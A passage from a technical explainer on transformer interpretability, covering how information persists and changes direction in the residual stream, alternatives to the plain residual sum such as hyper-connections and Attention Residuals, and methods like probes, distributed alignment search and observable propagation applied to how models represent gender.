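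If features pointed in random directions within 175 dimensions, the cosine between two of them would typically be about √(1/175) ≈ 0.076, twice the value for 768 dimensions. With 25 other features of equal strength present, the typical error in reading one feature would be 0.38 instead of 0.18.

### Sending a new signal through the stream

Oskin also tested whether a direction that no component was trained to read could carry a signal between layers. He proceeded as follows:

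1. He drew a direction at random and set up an attention head in layer 8 to write along it wherever the word "did" occurred.
2. He compared the average input to layer 10's MLP with and without this write, and used the difference as the read direction of a neuron there.
3. He set a threshold that kept the neuron quiet elsewhere, and gave it a write direction that raises the logit of "good".

Where the head fired, "good" rose from rank 920 to rank 3 among the possible next words. Elsewhere it fell from 1,751 to 1,816. The change also increased the model's loss on ordinary text by 0.111 nats.

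This shows that the stream can carry a signal along an arbitrary direction for two layers, but not that the signal needs unused dimensions. About 48% of a random direction's length lies inside the working subspace, and the circuit worked just as well when Oskin used directions that already had a meaning in the model. Its performance depended on how accurately he measured the neuron's read direction, and a random direction has the advantage that the experimenter knows it exactly.

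In a separate experiment, Oskin measured how well such writes last. He added a vector with a tenth of the stream's typical length at 10% of positions, ran the model to the end and compared the final stream with that of an unmodified run. The cosine similarity between the added vector and the resulting change in the final stream was 0.11 for writes made before layer 2. For writes made before the last layer, layer 11, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 depending on the kind of direction.

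The final difference in the stream is exactly the added vector plus every change it caused in later layers' outputs. A cosine of 0.11 between that difference and the vector therefore doesn't mean that 89% of the write has disappeared. If those changes are perpendicular to the vector, together they are about nine times as long as it is. The write is then still completely intact, but most of the final difference consists of other components' responses to it. Random directions were preserved best at every depth, which makes sense if the trained components respond to them least.

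Early writes also affected other positions much more. When Oskin wrote before layer 0, the positions where nothing was added changed 40% as much as the positions written to, compared with only 4% for writes before layer 11. An early write passes through more attention layers that can copy its effects to other positions.

### When information changes direction

The information can also stay in the stream while the direction that represents it changes. Suppose a stream has two axes, and (2, 0) means "female". If an MLP layer reads the first axis and adds (0, 2), the stream becomes (2, 2). The vector that represents "female" has turned by 45 degrees, but a component that reads the first axis still gets 2. If the layer adds (−2, 2) instead, the stream becomes (0, 2). That component then gets 0, and only components that read the second axis can still use the information.

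This is a problem for the logit lens, which gives no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The tuned lens from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* corrects for it with a learned translation for each layer, which turns the stream x into

x + Wx + b

before the unembedding. Training adjusts the matrix W and the vector b until the resulting probabilities come as close as possible to the model's final ones. The matrix can move information from the directions that a layer uses to those that the unembedding reads. The vector can make up for anything that later layers add regardless of the prompt. One shared translation wouldn't work for all layers, because both corrections depend on which layers are still to come.

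These translations make the lens's predictions much better at intermediate depths, including for GPT-Neo-2.7B. A trained translation might rely on correlations that the model ignores, but in the paper's tests, the features with the most influence on the lens's output also influenced the model's output. Like the logit lens, the tuned lens can miss information that isn't relevant to predicting the next token.

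Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to look for features that persist across layers, without choosing the features beforehand. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each stream vector as a sum of a few of them. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one dictionary on the streams from all layers of a model, mostly using Pythia models. Because each layer only adds to the stream, they expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on.

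For any one token, however, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer could differ between tokens. A feature's activity was spread over far fewer layers for one token than for all tokens together, with only about 1–10% of the variance. This was puzzling because the stream vectors at neighbouring layers were quite similar. Translating every layer with a tuned lens beforehand made little difference.

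A feature that switches off in this dictionary may still be in the stream. The dictionary gives each feature the same direction at every layer, so a feature whose direction changes between layers may no longer match its entry. In the main experiments, the dictionary also keeps only the 32 strongest features for each vector, so a feature can drop out just because others have grown. Lawson and colleagues name changing representations, and perhaps the increasing size of the changes to the stream, as obstacles to their method.

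In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) used a dictionary, called a crosscoder, that lets each feature have a different direction at each layer. The crosscoder treats directions at different layers as the same feature if they are active on the same inputs. In an 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer and faded before and after it, often gradually. Many remained substantial across most or all layers. The features' directions were much more stable across layers than chance, but they drifted considerably even where the feature was strong.

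In a related test on a single MLP layer, many features appeared both in the stream before the layer and in what the layer wrote, often along rather different directions. This suggests that MLP layers pass on some information and change only its direction. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that features aren't "simply passively relayed", though they present the work as preliminary. Even when two versions of a feature are active on the same inputs, the later one may not come from the earlier one, since two layers could compute it separately.

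If layers add rotated copies of a vector, the original can remain in the stream, as in the example where the stream goes from (2, 0) to (2, 2). Oskin's measurements fit this. He added a vector before layer 3 and measured the resulting change in the stream three layers later. The change had a cosine of 0.70 with the original vector and 0.60 with a version rotated the way the whole stream had rotated. So the added vector mostly kept its direction while the layers added their responses to the stream.

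### Do late layers use what earlier layers computed?

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the outputs of all later layers changed. They used ten maths problems and recorded the largest relative change. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' outputs considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet the late layers were about as important for the model's predictions as the early ones. The late layers seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of each other, using information already in the stream by the middle of the model.

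The contrast was greater across positions. Skipping a layer only at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later ones for nearly all layers in the second half of the model. At about the same depth, the logit lens's predictions began to approach the model's final ones. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models trained on protein sequences, where skipping late layers usually changed the remaining computation only slightly.

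Another of their experiments, on Llama 3.1 8B, tested more directly when information moves. They replaced the stream of one token at one layer with an average vector, which removes nearly everything specific to that token. In an arithmetic problem, this changed the answer at layers up to about the middle of the model. It had little effect at later layers, because later positions had already received the information needed for the answer. The pattern was less clear for a question that required combining two facts, but replacements in the second half of the model again had little effect.

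If the princess prompt works the same way, the gender information should reach "lost" by about the middle of the model, and what later layers do at "princess" should hardly affect the pronoun. This prediction is extrapolated from much larger models and different tasks. Skipping single layers can also understate their importance, because other layers may compensate through self-repair.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* attributes the weak influence of late layers to the growth of the stream. That probably explains part of it, but steady growth alone wouldn't produce the sharp change that Csordás and colleagues found in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. Training may also favour a division of labour in which the second half of the model specialises in predicting the next token.

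### Present, decodable and used

"The stream at this layer contains the gender" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The stream would be different if the gender were different | Compare the streams for matched prompts |
| Decodable | A probe can recover the gender from the stream | Train a probe at that layer and test it on new examples |
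| Used | A later component's output depends on the gender in this stream | Change the gender information there and measure the effect |

A linear probe can fail to find information that is present in the residual stream. Dilution and interference can make it too faint to detect, and a probe trained at one layer can fail at another because the direction that encodes the information has changed. The model may still use information that a linear probe misses, because a layer with thousands of neurons can compute functions that a linear probe can't.

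Oskin used his artificial signals to show that information in the stream can have little effect on the output unless a later component reads it. He wrote a direction into the stream at layer 8 and measured its effect on an unrelated word. This alone improved the word's rank by a factor of only 1.1. He then added a neuron in layer 10 that read the direction and promoted the word, which raised the factor to 3.5. The neuron had no effect without the signal.

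In the princess prompt, a probe might likewise recover the gender perfectly from the stream at "princess" after the last attention layer, when that information can no longer affect the pronoun.

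## Models that replace the plain sum

In the models described so far, each layer receives the sum of all earlier outputs, each with a weight of 1. Two recent designs change this. Hyper-connections keep several residual streams in parallel at each position. Attention Residuals replace the running total with a weighted average of the earlier outputs, with separate weights for each layer.

### Several streams side by side

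Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single stream at each position with n streams of the same width, usually four. All of them start as copies of the token embedding. The attention heads and the MLP of a layer take turns, so call each of them a sublayer. With two streams x₁ and x₂, a sublayer F does the following:

- Read: its input is u = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂.
- Mix: x₁ becomes m₁₁x₁ + m₁₂x₂, and x₂ becomes m₂₁x₁ + m₂₂x₂.
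- Write: it adds w₁F(u) to the first stream and w₂F(u) to the second.

After the last layer, the model adds the streams together and unembeds the total. Training sets the numbers r, m and w separately for each sublayer. In the "dynamic" version, which most of the experiments used, they also depend on what the streams contain, so they differ from token to token. Each number multiplies a whole vector, so a mixing weight can't pass on the gender information in a stream without also passing on the rest.

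At the start of training, each sublayer reads one stream and adds its output to every stream with a weight of 1, without mixing the streams. The streams therefore stay identical, and the model computes exactly what an ordinary transformer would.

With only one stream, a learned mixing weight isn't much use because it multiplies everything written to the stream so far. Weakening layer 5's output also weakens layer 2's. With two streams, the model can weaken one and preserve the contents of the other. This fits the results of Zhu and colleagues, who trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1.2 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens each.

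| Streams | Validation loss | Average accuracy on other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 2.811 | 62.5 |
| 1, learned weights | 2.819 | 62.3 |
| 2 | 2.802 | 63.0 |
| 4 | 2.781 | 63.8 |
| 8 | 2.778 | 62.8 |

Four streams lowered the loss by 0.030, which made the correct next token about 3% more probable on average. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the loss fell by 0.022 and average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.0%. The sublayers keep their normal width, so four streams added only 0.15% to that model's computation, but they increased its memory use in training by 28%.

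Zhu and colleagues also worked out how much each sublayer's output contributed to each later input in the 1B model. Most sublayers relied on the few outputs just before them and on some of the earliest ones. In about the first half of the model, attention outputs contributed little to inputs after the next MLP. If an attention head in that half moved the princess's gender to "lost", an MLP would probably have to pass it on for layers much further on to use it.

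The token embedding contributed to most sublayers but not to the final total, because the model kept long-lasting information in two streams with opposite signs, so that it cancelled when the streams were added. In a single stream, cancelling the information would also remove it for all later layers.

### Mixing that preserves the total

Every later mixing step acts on what an early sublayer wrote, so small gains or losses multiply with depth. Suppose two streams hold values of 2 and 0 along a gender direction, and each step uses the mixing matrix [1 0.2; 0.2 1]. After one step the values are 2 and 0.4, so the total grows from 2 to 2.4. Each step multiplies the total by 1.2, so after 44 steps it is about 3,000 times its original size. With [0.7 0.1; 0.1 0.7], the total falls by a fifth at each step, and after 44 steps less than a ten-thousandth of it is left. The same product of matrices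 also scales the gradients during training.

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, observed this in a 27-billion-parameter model at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They measured the worst-case gain across all mixing steps, which would be 1 if mixing neither amplified nor shrank anything. It peaked at about 3,000. The training loss also jumped around step 12,000, when the gradients became unstable. Zhu and colleagues had seen no such jumps in their smaller models.

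Manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC, allow only mixing matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. An example is [0.8 0.2; 0.2 0.8]:

| Mixing steps | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.006 | 0.994 | 2 |

The total stays the same because the columns sum to 1. The new total is (m₁₁ + m₂₁)x₁ + (m₁₂ + m₂₂)x₂, and both brackets equal 1. Because the rows sum to 1, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones, so no value can exceed the largest one before the step. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so both properties hold over any number of steps. (The sublayers' own writes still change the total, of course.)

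However, mixing shrinks the difference between the streams to 60% of its previous size at each step in this example, so the streams are nearly identical after ten steps. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, about 41% of the difference would remain after 44 steps. Weak mixing therefore helps when the streams need to hold different information.

DeepSeek's method only approximates the constraint because it alternately rescales rows and columns and stops after 20 rounds. The worst-case gain reached about 1.6. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) satisfies the constraint exactly by building each matrix as a weighted average of permutations. The matrix in the example is 80% "leave the streams alone" and 20% "swap them". Yang and Gao report results as good as mHC's or better.

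The 27B model with mHC and four streams ended training with a loss 0.021 below that of an ordinary model. It scored 51.0 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 43.8 for the ordinary model, and 63.4 compared with 59.0 on the exam questions of MMLU. The unconstrained version also beat the ordinary model on all eight benchmarks, despite its enormous signal gains, but mHC outperformed it on seven of them. Xie and colleagues found that mHC's advantage over the ordinary model shrank only slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters.

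Most of the overhead comes from moving data. By DeepSeek's count, an ordinary residual connection moves about three numbers in or out of memory per stream dimension, for each token at each sublayer, while four-stream hyper-connections move about 34. After DeepSeek optimised the code, mHC lengthened training by 6.7%. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 uses mHC. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, says the model has four streams.

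### Choosing among earlier outputs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, start from dilution, the fading of each layer's share as the sum grows. Their design, from the company Moonshot AI, stores the embedding and the sublayer outputs v₁, v₂, … separately. The input to sublayer l is then

αₗ₀v₀ + αₗ₁v₁ + … + αₗ,ₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

where v₀ is the embedding. To get the weights α, the model normalises each stored vector, takes its dot product with a query vector and applies softmax to the scores. This resembles attention, but over earlier layers at the same position instead of earlier tokens. The query is a learned vector that belongs to the sublayer and is the same for every token. The weights still vary between tokens, because the stored vectors do.

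Suppose the embedding of "princess" gets a score of 6 and 50 later outputs each get 0. Since e⁶ is about 403, the embedding receives 403/453 of the weight, or 89%. With a score of 2, it would receive only 13%. So old information can reach a late sublayer almost undiluted, but only if that sublayer's query matches it well. A sublayer can also ignore an output without deleting it for other sublayers.

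Storing every output takes a lot of memory in a large model, so Block Attention Residuals divide the sublayers into blocks, about eight in the large experiments, and add up the outputs within each block as usual. Each sublayer then attends to the embedding, the totals of the finished blocks and the running total of its own block. Chen and colleagues report that this keeps most of the gain.

The Kimi Team's largest comparison used Kimi Linear, an architecture with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In its project summary, the team reports that the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 36.9 to 44.4, and that scores on eight other benchmarks rose by 0.9 to 3.6 points. The team also reports that the block version matches the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. In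 *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka writes that Moonshot reported an overhead of about 4% in training and 2% in use.

Raschka points out in *Attention Residuals* that the released Kimi Linear model has ordinary residual connections, so it uses a plain sum. Moonshot's later open-weight model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses Attention Residuals. Kimi (2026) claims that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but this figure also includes the effects of several other changes to the architecture, training and data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses the block version of Attention Residuals.

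### Is the plain sum a bottleneck?

These gains could arise because a single stream can't carry everything later layers need. *xHC* (2026), which extends hyper-connections to more streams, states that a single stream limits how much information can flow between layers. But the gains could also arise because the new designs are easier to train. In that case, an ordinary model would have room for the same information, but training would be worse at finding weights that use it.

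In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, adding space to the stream did little by itself, which suggests that a lack of space is not the main problem. They tried two other methods that double the size of the stream, AltUp and ResiDual, and both had a higher loss than the ordinary model. When they kept four streams but fixed the read and mixing weights at their starting values, the improvement fell from 0.030 to 0.009. Going from four streams to eight gained only 0.003.

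Studies of trained models also suggest that they make only limited use of the extra streams. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that after an early stage the streams often barely mix, and that the signal and the interpretable features concentrate in one dominant stream. Such a model works much like an ordinary transformer. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) likewise finds weak mixing and concentrated reading and writing, though its ablations show that the model can't be reduced to just two streams.

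There is also direct evidence that these models are easier to train. Zhu and colleagues' ordinary 7B model had frequent spikes in its training loss, while the version with hyper-connections had none. Attention Residuals made gradients more even across depth. The reasons Zhu and colleagues gave for their design were problems with gradients and with neighbouring layers becoming too similar, not a lack of space.

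Still, capacity may matter somewhat. Alimaskina and colleagues improved several mHC variants by giving the streams different starting points, which reduced one stream's dominance. This is consistent with the unused streams having offered useful capacity, although the different starting points could also simply have helped training.

It is also unclear which part of hyper-connections produces the improvement. In a preliminary test by Xie and colleagues, learned mixing alone produced 0.022 of the total 0.027 improvement, which they took as a sign that exchanging information between streams is critical. But *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) finds that mixing helps less under DeepSeek's constraint, and that learned reading and writing without mixing remains competitive with mHC.

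The results therefore show that giving every output the same weight isn't the best design for training, but they are weak evidence that ordinary models run out of room in the residual stream. Training an ordinary model to imitate a hyper-connection model of the same size would help test this. If it succeeded, the plain sum must have enough room. If it failed, the cause could be either a lack of room or difficulty in training.

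### Analysing circuits without a single sum

Much of the mathematics of circuits still applies, because in both designs a sublayer still receives a weighted sum of earlier outputs. If c is the weight of an early component's output Wz in a later component's input, the later one receives cRWz from it directly, before normalisation. The virtual weights RW from the plain sum are simply multiplied by c. In hyper-connections with fixed weights, c is the same for every prompt, so a researcher can calculate it without running the model. In dynamic hyper-connections and Attention Residuals, c depends on the prompt, much as attention weights do, so ablating a component can change c for other components too.

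Direct logit attribution also works if one includes these factors. It is especially simple with exact mHC mixing and a final sum over the streams, because mixing can't change the total. A sublayer's contribution to the final total is its output multiplied by the sum of its write weights, however many mixing steps follow. But mHC also forbids negative read and write weights, so a model can't store information with opposite signs in two streams.

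Patching needs more care. An experimenter who wants to replace everything the model holds at "princess" at some depth has to replace all the streams, or in Attention Residuals every stored output up to that depth. Patching one stream tests only that stream, and a null result could mean another stream holds a copy. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) adapts activation patching and ablation to mHC models. A post on the LessWrong forum, *mhc interp 1 previous token heads become attention sinks*, compares mHC models with ordinary ones. According to its title, heads that normally attend to the previous token become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on a token with little relevant content. If this holds more widely, circuits that depend on previous-token heads, such as induction, might look different in mHC models.

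Attention Residuals seem easier to interpret because you can see how much weight a layer gives to each earlier output. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) tested this on two models with 0.6 billion parameters. One was an ordinary model inside an Attention Residuals wrapper that set the weights by a fixed rule favouring recent layers, so its weights didn't depend on the text. In the other, trained with Attention Residuals from the start, ablations revealed three distinct pathways: early MLP layers drew on the embedding, early attention and MLP layers drew on the current state, and late attention layers drew on older outputs. As with attention weights, a large weight doesn't show what information the layer used. The paper recommends treating the visible weights as hypotheses to test by intervention.

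## What it means for a model to represent gender

The claim that a model represents the princess's gender can mean at least four things. The model might store what the word "princess" means, what people associate with the word, which pronoun the text has used for her, or only that "her" is a likely next word.

### Four kinds of information

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) distinguish factual from stereotypical gender. Factual gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "princess" or "sister". Stereotypical gender is an association that can differ between times and cultures, such as "nurse" with women and "pilot" with men. A stated pronoun is one the text has already used for a person. Readiness to say "her" means that the stream at the current position gives "her" a high logit, whatever the reason.

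The table shows what information a model could use in four cases. The last column gives the expected continuation, and only the first row comes from a measurement.

| Text so far | Factual gender | Stereotypical gender | Stated pronoun | Expected pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The princess lost | Female | Female | None | her |
| The nurse lost | None | Female | None | her |
| Alex, who is female, lost | Female, from "female" | Weak or none | None | her |
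| The technician said they lost | None | Male | they | their |

"Princess" is a poor test case because its meaning and its associations point the same way. "Nurse" separates them, since "The nurse lost his keys" contradicts nothing in the meaning of "nurse". With Alex, the name leaves the gender open and the word "female" supplies it, so the model has to connect information from two positions. Even then the pronoun isn't certain, because the text could go on to call Alex "they". For the technician, the stereotype favours "his", and only the stated pronoun favours "their". (Pronoun fidelity is the term for continuing with the pronoun that the text has established.)

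How strongly a model predicts "her" also depends on grammar. The princess's gender is the same in "The princess is" and "The princess lost", but "her" is much less likely to come next after "The princess is". A model can also predict "her" without any information about gender. If a passage occurs twice, an induction head can copy "her" from the first occurrence, as it would any other word.

### What probes find

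Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, trained gender probes on each layer of BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and JINA Embeddings. These models are encoders, which turn a whole text into vectors instead of predicting the next word. The texts came from a collection of 396,347 biographies labeled with each person's gender and occupation.

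They scored the probes by compression rather than accuracy. The score is based on a hypothetical sender who transmits the gender labels to a receiver in blocks. At first, each label takes one bit. After each block, both sides train a probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block in fewer bits. If 1,000 labels take 250 bits in total, the probe has compressed them fourfold. A probe that needs few examples scores higher, so the measure reflects how easy the information is to extract.

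In the first layers, BERT-base showed no compression and BERT-large showed a lot. After that, both models followed the same pattern. Gender became harder to extract with depth, until at a layer near the end the trained model scored clearly below a version of itself with random weights. The score then rose again and was highest in the last layer.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that early layers abstract away from gender and later layers bring it back. But a low score doesn't show that the vectors no longer contain the information, since it could have become weaker or changed direction. The pattern also may not hold in models like GPT-2, which predict the next word.

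It is also unclear which kind of gender the probes found. Biographies often mention names, pronouns and occupations, so a probe could succeed using any of them. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define gender bias as gender information that is much easier to extract from the model than from the random version. By that definition, a model could count as biased merely because it represents what "she" means.

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested a weaker cue. They took requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and added an instruction to sign off with one of twenty names, the ten most common for men and the ten most common for women in the 1990 US census. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, a probe for the gender associated with the name was most accurate in layer 5, at 0.717. Accuracy in most later layers was between 0.61 and 0.68, compared with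 0.5 for guessing.

Another probe, which detected whether a request contained features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe" or "isn't it?", reached 0.988 in the same layer. The gap may be partly because the probes used the average of the vectors at all positions. A single name contributes little to that average, while the wording affects the whole request. A probe using only the vector at the name might score much higher than 0.717.

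The name's gender had virtually no effect on the length, complexity or style of the responses, but the wording did. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the network encodes the name's gender but doesn't use it in the output. This goes further than their evidence. The responses seem to have come from GPT-4, the default model in their paper, while the probes were on Llama. They also didn't measure pronouns, and a name's gender could have no effect on how formal a model's response is but still affect whether it contains "her" or "his".

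Being able to decode gender from the residual stream doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose the stream is (2, 2) for "princess" and (−2, −2) for "prince", and all later components read only the first number. A probe that reads only the second number always identifies the gender correctly, but changing that number has no effect on the pronoun. Similarly, in real models, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that some debiasing methods reduced the bias in a model's output while making gender easier to extract from its vectors.

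### Swapping gender between two prompts

Distributed Alignment Search, or DAS, looks for directions that make a difference when an experimenter changes them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it as a form of activation patching that swaps only part of a vector. Gender has no reason to lie along a single coordinate of the stream, so the method rotates the stream first. Let h₁ be the stream vector in the prompt under study and h₂ the vector in another prompt. The patched vector is

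h′ = Qᵀ[(I − D)Qh₁ + DQh₂]

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) writes the rotated vector as z = Qh, where Q is a matrix whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. D is a matrix with ones on the diagonal for the coordinates to swap and zeros everywhere else, and I is the identity matrix. The formula takes the chosen coordinates from the second prompt and the rest from the first, then rotates the result back with Qᵀ to give h′. The model continues its run from h′.

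For a small example, suppose a stream with two dimensions stores gender along (0.6, 0.8), with positive values for female, and age along (−0.8, 0.6), with positive values for old. These two directions are the rows of Q. We can then give "princess" the gender of "king":

| | Stream | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| "princess" | (2, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| "king" | (−2.8, −0.4) | −2 | 2 |
| "princess" after the swap | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | −1 |

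The new vector is male and young, like a prince. If the model now prefers "his" to "her", later components must depend on what the swap changed. If we instead swapped the first number of each stream vector without the rotation, we would get (−2.8, 1). Its gender is −0.88 and its age is 2.84, so the swap would change the princess's gender only partly and would also raise her age above the king's.

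Nobody knows Q beforehand, so DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts Q by gradient descent until the swaps produce the pronoun that fits the second prompt. Researchers then test Q on new pairs of prompts and report how often a swap has the predicted effect. To choose how many coordinates to swap, they can train a separate rotation for each number and keep the best. A later version of the method, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number during training.

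A swap can succeed even if the subspace doesn't hold what the researcher thinks. Geiger and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". They found a subspace that seemed to hold this relation, and swapping it always had the predicted effect. Further analysis showed that it held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. Similarly, a subspace that turns "her" into "his" when we swap it between "princess" and "prince" might hold the identity of the word rather than just its gender.

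More varied pairs would help rule this out. If we take the coordinates from "waitress" and put them into "king", the model should choose "her" but otherwise continue as if the text were about a king. We could also learn the rotation from "princess" and "prince" and test it on "nurse" and "pilot". If it worked there too, the model would probably store factual and stereotypical gender along the same directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the remaining coordinates as a subspace that shouldn't matter for the behaviour, so we could also check that swapping them leaves the pronoun unchanged.

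### An early benchmark for such directions

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared DAS with six other ways of finding directions, including linear probes. They used 29 grammatical tasks and Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. One task, new to their benchmark, was gender agreement, in which two sentences differ in gender, so the next word should be "he" in one and "she" in the other.

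They swapped a single direction. If a is a vector of length 1 along it, the formula becomes

h′ = h₁ + (a · h₂ − a · h₁)a

In the example above, a is (0.6, 0.8) and the bracket is −2 − 2 = −4, so h′ is again (−0.4, −2.2).

If gender affects the pronoun, the residual stream must contain information about gender at one or more positions in every layer. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for a gender direction at many positions in each layer, took the largest effect in each layer, and averaged these effects over the layers.

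The score measures how much a swap changes the odds between two words. If "she" is six times as likely as "he" before the swap, and "he" is six times as likely as "she" afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 36. The score is the natural logarithm of that factor, or about 3.6.

A high score for DAS needs care, because its training uses the model's output. In earlier work, a version of DAS had large effects even in models with random weights, which can't have learned anything about gender. Arora and colleagues therefore added a control task. They kept the sentences but replaced the target words "he" and "she" with "dog" and "give", so that a successful swap had to produce an arbitrary word. They then subtracted the score on this task from the original one. These are the results for the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, averaged over all 29 tasks:

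| Method | Effect of the swap | After subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference between the two groups' averages | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

(The probe's score rises because in some places its swaps favoured the wrong control word.)

DAS had by far the largest effect, but it no longer ranked first after accounting for the control. Training the probe doesn't involve the model's output, but swapping the direction it found still changed the odds by a factor of about 39. So a direction that separates two groups is often one the model uses, although high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee this. The averages don't show how well any method worked for gender in particular.

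### Tracing "she" minus "he" back through the weights

One can also derive a gender direction from the model's weights, with almost no data, using observable propagation (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2024). An observable is any weighted sum of logits, such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he".

Write u for the unembedding vector of "she" minus that of "he". If a head puts attention weight A on an earlier name, where the stream is x, direct logit attribution gives its contribution to the logit difference as

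u · (A W_OV x) = A (W_OVᵀ u) · x

The vector W_OVᵀ u is a direction in the residual stream at the name's position. The larger x's component along it, the more the head shifts the prediction from "he" towards "she".

We can check this in the invented model with four axes (noun, gender, transitive verb, pronoun expected). The unembedding vector for "her" minus the one for "his" is (0, 2, 0, 0). The head copies the gender axis unchanged, so the direction at the noun is also (0, 2, 0, 0). The embedding of "princess" is (1, 2, 0, 0), and its dot product with that direction is 4. Multiplying by the attention weight of 0.9 gives 3.6, which is exactly the lead of "her" over "his" in that model.

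The calculation is exact for a single head if the attention weights stay fixed and there is no normalisation. For a path through several heads, one multiplies by each head's transposed OV matrix in turn. MLP layers aren't linear, so Dunefsky and Cohan approximate them by their gradient at a chosen input. Normalisation hardly affected the directions in the tasks they checked, where those calculated with and without it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998.

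They applied the method to GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. For each head, they compared the direction for "she" minus "he" with the direction for "her" minus "him". The cosine similarity was highest in heads 17.14 (0.988), 18.11 (0.983), 15.13 (0.982) and 13.11 (0.935). These are the top four of 384 heads, so they aren't typical of the model. But path patching on prompts with men's and women's names showed that three of them, 17.14, 13.11 and 15.13, had the largest effects on the choice between "she" and "he", and also on the choice between "her" and "him". The heads with the most effect on pronoun choice therefore respond to nearly the same direction for both pairs.

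Head 18.11 had one of the longest gender directions but did not have a large effect in the patching experiment. Dunefsky and Cohan suspect its attention is the reason. Observable propagation covers only what a head does with the vectors it attends to, so it can't show whether the head attends to the name.

They also checked the directions on about a million tokens of text, where the values along the two directions were closely related, with an r² of 0.96 for head 17.14, 0.95 for 15.13 and 0.82 for 13.11. In another test, the direction for "she" minus "he" predicted the model's preference between the pronouns with an r² of about 0.945, which a regression needed 60 training prompts to match.

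For occupations, they added the logits of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary", subtracted those of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor", and traced the result back to the name in prompts such as "My friend Jane is an excellent". Along a path through heads 6.6 and 9.1, this gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.966 to the one for "she" minus "he". In ordinary text, the tokens furthest along it were mostly women's names, such as "Rita" and "Catherine", while those furthest in the opposite direction were generally words such as "husband", "brother" and "his".

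Dunefsky and Cohan conclude that the model uses the same features to choose a pronoun and to guess an occupation. But some of the similarity between the two directions may come from the path. Both are traced back through the same two heads, and if these heads respond mainly to one direction, other pairs of words would also give directions close to it. Tracing an unrelated pair back along the same path would show how much of the similarity is specific to gender. In the prompts, the model also has to guess an occupation from a name, so the results don't show how it stores the association with women when the subject of the sentence is "the nurse".

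### How much factual and stereotypical gender share

*GKnow* compares the two more directly. Each of its prompts combines a type of cue with a type of word to predict. In "The sister is nice, isn't", the cue is a noun with factual gender and the model has to predict a pronoun. In "The nurse identifies as", the cue is a stereotype and the model has to predict "female" or "male". For each combination, Veloso and Schütze used gradients to find the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, as a share of all connections in either circuit.

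| Circuits | Connections in common |
|---|---|
| Pronoun after "sister"; pronoun after "woman" | 67% |
| Pronoun after "sister"; pronoun after a name | 57% |
| Pronoun after "sister"; pronoun after "nurse" | 46% |
| Pronoun after "sister"; "female" or "male" after "sister" | 14% |

The words in the table stand for groups of prompts. The circuit for stereotypes differs somewhat from those for factual gender, but the circuits for predicting a pronoun and for predicting a word like "female" differ much more, even when the cue is the same.

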